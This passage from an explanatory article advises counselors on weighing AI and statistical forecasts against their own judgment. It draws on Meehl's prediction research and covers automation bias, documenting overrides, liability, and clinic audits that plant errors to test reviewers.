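| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The sum did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain."

Later research mostly supports this. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl found across 136 studies that formal rules were almost always at least as accurate as informal judgment. Recht reports the proportions from a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. The rules were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46 percent of the predictions, the two methods were about equal in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly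 better in fewer than 6 percent.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues is more relevant to counseling because it covers predictions by mental health practitioners. According to Recht, the statistical method was more accurate than the clinician in 52 percent of its 48 comparisons, similarly accurate in 38 percent and less accurate in 10 percent. The therapists who foresaw only one of 40 deteriorations fit this pattern.

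Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from judging forecasts by their average success. Suppose 100 clients look identical in the available data, and 20 of them will get worse. A rule that predicts "will not get worse" for everyone is right 80 times. A counselor who knows that about 20 will get worse, and picks 20 by feel, will on average pick four who do and 16 who don't. His predictions are right for those four and for 64 of the 80 clients he didn't pick, 68 in total. Unless he has information that the rule doesn't use, predicting that some of these clients will get worse lowers his average accuracy.

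*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) notes that one body of research has found statistical models more accurate than clinicians, even when the clinicians could collect whatever data they preferred. Many counselors would say they have more information than a model because they have met the client, but that may not make their judgment more accurate. The review also cautions that many of the broad comparisons mix psychology and medicine with fields such as finance, and that some newer research has found that simple rules of thumb, which researchers proposed as models of human judgment, can outperform statistical models.

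Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether someone will break parole. He considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. A formula is suited to predicting whether a client will end therapy worse than she started, but not to working out what her father's death has come to mean to her. The evidence also covers only rules whose accuracy researchers have measured, so it gives no reason to trust a chatbot's opinion about a case.

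### The professor's broken leg

Meehl did allow for exceptions. In his best-known example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the table and predict that he will stay home, because the injury matters a great deal and the table doesn't account for it.

A counselor may learn something that invalidates a warning. For example, a client may have misread the questionnaire and marked 4 for "almost never" on every item. If she fills it in again and her total drops from 90 to 58, the original warning is no longer valid.

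Most reasons for doubting a warning are much weaker. The counselor in the opening case was surprised because his client came on time and did her exercises, but many earlier clients who got worse must also have been punctual, and the formula's error rate already includes them. A week of flu is a better reason for doubt, though other people in the data had also been ill when they filled in the form. Her new night shifts may explain why her score rose, but if she will still be working nights next month, they give the counselor no reason to expect it to fall.

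A counselor who treats every such reason as a broken leg, and so overrides the formula, loses the formula's advantage. In a made-up example of 100 yes-or-no forecasts, the tool alone is right 80 times and the counselor alone 70 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, where the tool is right 24 times and the counselor 14.

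| How the counselor handles the 38 disagreements | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 80 |
| Always follows his own view | 70 |
| Overrides 10 times for a decisive fact and is right 8 times | 86 |
| Overrides 30 times and is right 12 times | 74 |

A counselor who overrides the tool in ten well-chosen cases forecasts more accurately than either the tool or the counselor alone. If he overrides it in 30, he corrects four more of its mistakes but also rejects 16 more of its correct forecasts. He would probably remember the corrections better, since a client who does well after he ignored a warning seems to prove him right.

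Before overriding a forecast because of a fact about the client, the counselor can ask whether that fact is really missing from the tool's data, and whether it would change his forecast for anyone with the same score. He should also ask whether he would have looked for it if the tool had agreed with him. If not, the fact may be an excuse rather than a good reason to override the forecast.

### What a forecast can't decide

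None of this research shows that software should choose the treatment. Recht points out that somebody has to decide in advance how to score a prediction, and that this choice largely determines which method comes out best. By average success, the best rule for the 100 clients was never to give a warning. Similarly, ranking treatments by their expected effect on symptom scores means assuming that symptoms matter most.

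The depressed client may have another goal. Suppose a well-tested tool predicts that her score would fall by 12 points if she worked on her daily activities and by 8 if she kept talking about her father. Even if both predictions are right and she believes them, she could reasonably choose to keep talking about her father, because she has avoided the subject for years and wants to stop.

People can disagree about a diagnosis because they disagree about how much risk warrants action. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* concludes that differences between clinicians and formulas in medical diagnosis probably arise because they apply different thresholds for calling a result positive. Similarly, a counselor who worries about a client the software hasn't flagged may agree with its estimate of a 15 percent risk but consider that high enough to act on.

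It therefore helps to separate two reasons for not following an AI output. If a counselor thinks the forecast is wrong, he is making a factual claim that he can later compare with what happened. If he accepts the forecast but the client prefers another course, a bad result doesn't prove the decision wrong. He has to ask her what she prefers, though, because his guess would be another forecast, and counselors' accuracy at predicting clients' preferences has probably not been tested.

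### Accepting advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the opposite problem. A counselor may accept a wrong output without enough checking, or miss a problem because the software didn't report it.

*Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), describes how Gabriel Cline, a psychologist in Missouri, used an AI system that repeatedly produced incorrect test results. He noticed the errors because he knew the test well, and he said he might have accepted the results without this expertise. He compares AI to a capable intern whose work needs supervision. The comparison is limited because an intern can usually say which parts of a report they were unsure about.

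Arcuri-Sanders, in *Is it Ethical to Use ChatGPT for Diagnosis and Treatment Planning?*, describes a less experienced supervisee who had asked a chatbot which interventions help an adolescent girl overcome social anxiety and had tried its suggestion, cognitive restructuring (examining and revising anxious thoughts). The supervisee cited AI in the progress note and wrote that the girl met the criteria for social anxiety disorder. When Arcuri-Sanders asked whether those were the criteria in the current diagnostic manual, the supervisee answered, "They should be."

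The supervisee was right to protect the girl's privacy by describing her only in general terms, but this meant the chatbot couldn't have assessed her. Cognitive restructuring may be a good treatment for social anxiety, but nobody had established that she had social anxiety.

Arcuri-Sanders has the supervisee repeat the search in Google Scholar, which turns up many research articles. These provide better evidence about the treatment, but the supervisee still can't diagnose this adolescent from research on adolescents in general.

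Explanations from the software don't reliably solve the problem. An explanation helps if the counselor can check it, for example when it lists three questionnaire answers that have changed since last week. A fluent paragraph about why a client "presents with avoidant features" may only make a wrong output more convincing. The alliance model that wrongly rated a client's politeness as respect could also generate explanations for its ratings.

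A clinic can use 20 old cases with known outcomes to test how its counselors respond to wrong advice. Each counselor first answers alone, then sees advice that the clinic has made wrong in some cases, and answers again. The clinic should count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. If there are five of each, average accuracy stays the same even though counselors gave up five correct answers. If the clinic adds explanations to the advice in half of the cases, chosen at random, the results would show whether explanations help counselors reject wrong advice or only persuade them to follow more of it.

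### Whether counselors lose skill

A counselor can catch an error only if he could have done at least part of the task himself. Recht argues that the erosion of expertise is a natural drawback of decision-support systems, but doesn't measure it. Some practitioners told Blease and colleagues that they feared losing skill, but their opinion, though informed, can't show that anyone's skill has declined. The respondents who left comments had a median age of 51, compared with 44 for those who didn't, so many of them learned to plan a treatment long before chatbots could do it.

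Trainees may never acquire the skills that experienced counselors risk losing. Cline recognized a wrong test result because of years of experience with correct ones. A trainee whose software has always scored the tests and drafted the formulations may not recognize a wrong one, and the supervisor may not notice this gap while the software works well.

Sensible precautions against losing skill take little effort. A counselor can write one case formulation in five without AI, and a trainee can write every formulation unaided before seeing a chatbot's version. To check whether skills are declining, a clinic can have supervisors rate some of the unaided formulations each year without being told when each one was written.

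### What to do when the output and the counselor disagree

The following procedure takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to reserve it for outputs that could change a client's care.

1. Write down your own view before opening the output. One line is enough, such as "Tired but engaged; I'd say a 10 percent chance that she ends therapy worse." Once a counselor has seen a red warning, he can't find out what he would have thought without it. With an AI scribe, he can jot down the three most important points of the session before reading the draft.
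2. Read the output, including the data behind it. Check that it concerns the right client, the right date and the question you are asking.
3. If you disagree, name the fact that explains why. "Clinical judgment" isn't a fact. If you can't name one, the forecast should usually stand, and you should at least ask the client about it.
4. Consult someone when a mistake could cause serious harm or would be hard to undo. Give the colleague the facts first, and reveal the output and your own opinion only after they have said what they think.
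5. Document the decision and the reason on the same day. Say what would change your mind.

The third step applies to forecasts from tested tools. A counselor doesn't need a special fact to reject a chatbot's suggestion.

Suppose the software in the opening case also recommends replacing the conversations about the client's father with activity planning, and the counselor and client decide against it. With invented details, his note could look like this:

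| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| My view beforehand | Engaged but tired. About a 10 percent chance that she ends therapy worse. |
| Output | Red progress warning before session 6. Score 90, expected about 74. Software recommends activity planning in place of work on her father. |
| Decision | I accept the warning. I don't follow the recommendation. |
| Reason | She reports four hours of sleep a night since her shifts changed after session 3. Scores began to rise then, two weeks before she first spoke about her father. We discussed the recommendation. She wants to continue and knows it may be hard. |
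| Safety | Asked directly about suicidal thoughts. She reports none, and her questionnaire agrees. |
| Consultation | Supervisor heard the case on the same day and agrees with the plan. |
| Plan | Continue, and plan each week around her shifts. Review after three sessions. If her score is still above 85 or she has missed work, we will reconsider the recommendation. |

In the note, he records what she wants as well as what he thinks, and he doesn't claim that the warning was wrong. To dispute the forecast, he would have needed a reason like "She had read the scale backward. Repeated the form in session; score 58."

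The counselor should also note his reasons, perhaps in two lines, when he follows an important recommendation from the software. Otherwise the record will contain reasons only for the decisions where he disagreed with it, and a reader might conclude that agreeing needs no explanation.

### Who answers for the result

Alex Siegel, an attorney and psychologist who works for ASPPB, says that practitioners may ultimately be responsible for how they use AI, even when another company supplies it. He says some states place the responsibility on the mental health professional and hold the platform harmless. He advises psychologists to document carefully how they chose a product and how they use it, and to get clients' permission.

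Rejecting an output can also lead to a claim. If a client attempts suicide a week after her counselor dismissed a flag, her lawyer will ask why he dismissed it. That is harder to answer in hindsight, because the court sees the one correct flag without the dozens of false ones. A note written the day he made the decision is therefore much more useful than a later explanation. He must never revise that note, but if he remembers something afterward, he can add it under the later date.

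The threat of a lawsuit may push counselors to follow software even when they have good reason not to. If a counselor wrongly overrides the software, the record will show that she ignored a warning, whereas if she follows its recommendation and changes treatment needlessly, her client will do a little worse than he might have and probably nobody will ever know. A counselor who makes whichever choice is easier to defend will therefore accept too many recommendations.

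Arcuri-Sanders suggests a better test, taken from the American Counseling Association's model for ethical decisions. A counselor should imagine explaining in public, or to a judge, how he reached the decision. "The program said so" and "I had a good feeling about her" would both sound weak. "I asked her, checked when the decline began and called my supervisor" would sound much better, whatever he decided.

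Before adopting a tool, a counselor in private practice should ask his malpractice insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI-informed decisions. He should also check the vendor's contract for a clause that makes him pay the vendor's legal costs.

### When overriding is expensive

A counselor may be allowed to override an AI recommendation but lack the time to do so. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes about ten minutes for a form and a call to a manager, a counselor who overrides six a week loses an hour. Many people would start to agree more often to avoid the extra work.

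The supervisee in Arcuri-Sanders's article used the chatbot between clients because it was on the phone and saved hours of paperwork after work. The supervisee was overwhelmed and feared that colleagues would think less of someone who couldn't carry a full caseload. Besides warning about AI, Arcuri-Sanders froze the caseload for a month and offered to replace three new intakes with a training course. Without that time, the supervisee would have struggled to follow advice to check more carefully.

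Employers can openly pressure counselors to rely on AI, for example by counting overrides as noncompliance in performance reviews. The pressure can also be indirect, as when Kaiser clinicians reportedly used an AI scribe because they feared discipline over late notes. A clinic that wants counselors to review high-stakes recommendations honestly should require as much effort to follow one as to reject it. It should also keep override counts out of decisions about individual pay and promotion, while still using them to check the tool.

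An insurer has a different kind of power because it can refuse to pay. Suppose it approves only four more sessions because its software predicts a good recovery, but the counselor thinks the client needs ten. The counselor can ask what the prediction is based on, send the insurer the facts it leaves out, and help the client appeal. If the appeal fails, the counselor should tell the client that the insurer limited the sessions, and write this in the record. Calling the shorter treatment the counselor's clinical recommendation would hide who made the decision.

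### How to tell review from routine approval

In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, the psychologist who reviewed the AI feedback didn't change any of the drafts. Every draft may have been good enough, or the psychologist may have started reading less carefully after seeing many good ones.

Some arithmetic shows how little an unbroken row of approvals reveals. If 5 percent of drafts need a change and a reviewer catches every one, the probability that 100 drafts in a row need none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. A careful reviewer would therefore almost certainly have changed something. But if the reviewer catches only one problem in five, only 1 percent of drafts lead to a change, and the probability of 100 approvals in a row rises to 37 percent. It is also 37 percent if only 1 percent of drafts need a change and the reviewer catches them all. The record looks the same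 whether the drafts are excellent or the reviewer is half asleep. (The calculation treats drafts as independent, though in practice errors may cluster around certain clients or topics.)

The clinic can tell these cases apart by planting errors. It takes real or invented drafts, puts in a known mistake and mixes them with the ordinary ones. Useful mistakes are the kind that matter and are easy to overlook:

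- a past suicidal thought that the draft describes as current;
- another client's questionnaire score;
- a missing "not";
- a task that the client has already refused;
- a summary that leaves out her remark about being afraid of her husband.

The last one tests whether the reviewer notices what the software failed to report.

Reviewers should know that the clinic plants drafts containing errors, but not when. A second person has to stop each planted draft before it reaches a client or a record. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, so one round isn't enough to rank individual reviewers. But the result does help interpret approvals of ordinary drafts. If the catch rate is 80 percent and 5 percent of drafts need changes, the probability of 100 approvals in a row is only 1.7 percent, so a run that long would suggest that the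 drafts really are good.

The time reviewers spend on a note is another clue. Eight seconds is too short to compare a two-page note with a session. A longer time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the note open while doing something else.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that counselors are passive, and a rate near 100 percent could mean that the tool is useless or that counselors are stubborn. Clinics can learn more from changes in the rate and differences between counselors. If one counselor overrides 40 percent of progress warnings and her colleagues with similar clients override 10 percent, someone should read a few of her notes, because she may have found a fault in the tool.

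Meehl's answer to clinicians who believed they could spot exceptions was that "we can check up on him actuarially." A clinic can do this by following clients after overrides. It should look separately at overrides in which the counselor disputed the forecast, because those are predictions that could turn out wrong. A high success rate doesn't by itself show skill. If only 20 percent of a tool's warnings are correct, a counselor who dismisses them at random will be right 80 percent of the time. He shows skill only if fewer than 20 percent of the clients whose warnings he dismissed deteriorate.

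Suppose the counselors in a clinic dismiss warnings about 40 clients, and 12 of those clients get worse. Eight would be expected by chance, and 12 or more would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The clinic therefore has reason to read the notes on those 12 clients, but not yet to restrict counselors' freedom to dismiss warnings. Comparing all 40 clients with those whose counselors followed the warnings is harder, because the extra help may have kept some clients in the second group from getting worse.

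None of these checks covers the alliance, so the clinic also needs clients to rate it regularly. Clients in the Swedish trial answered six questions each week, which is few enough for ordinary practice. In an exploratory analysis, people with a stronger alliance in one phase of treatment had slightly less social anxiety in the next, though Hlynsson and colleagues say this result would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

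The clinic should compare each client's ratings with her own earlier ones, since some people give everyone high marks. If half the counselors start using a tool in March and the rest in June, a drop in March ratings only among the first group's clients suggests that the tool caused it. The clinic should also count cancellations and dropouts, because the most upset clients may leave without filling in another form.

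### When to suspend a tool

A clinic should decide what would make it stop using a tool before anyone has become attached to it. These signs justify at least a temporary suspension:

- An error that could have seriously harmed a client got past review, even if no harm followed.
- Reviewers miss many planted errors, and still do so after they have had more time and training.
- The tool's warnings are correct much less often than its tests suggested, or it misses many more cases.
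- Results are clearly worse for one group of clients.
- Alliance ratings fall, or more clients leave, among those whose counselors use the tool.
- Counselors report that they can't override it without a penalty.
- The vendor changes the model and can't say how the new version performs.

The last sign is easy to miss because a model may be replaced overnight by a new one with the same name. The Swedish trial used one OpenAI model for the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that. A clinic whose model changed would have to restart its review record, since 100 good drafts from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

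Suspending an AI tool can also cause harm. If a clinic switches off progress warnings after a faulty update, some clients may get worse without anyone noticing. Clients should keep filling in their questionnaires, and counselors should read the scores themselves before each session until the clinic has tested the repaired tool on old cases. A clinic that suspends an AI scribe has to give counselors time to write notes themselves, or some may paste material from their sessions into a public chatbot.
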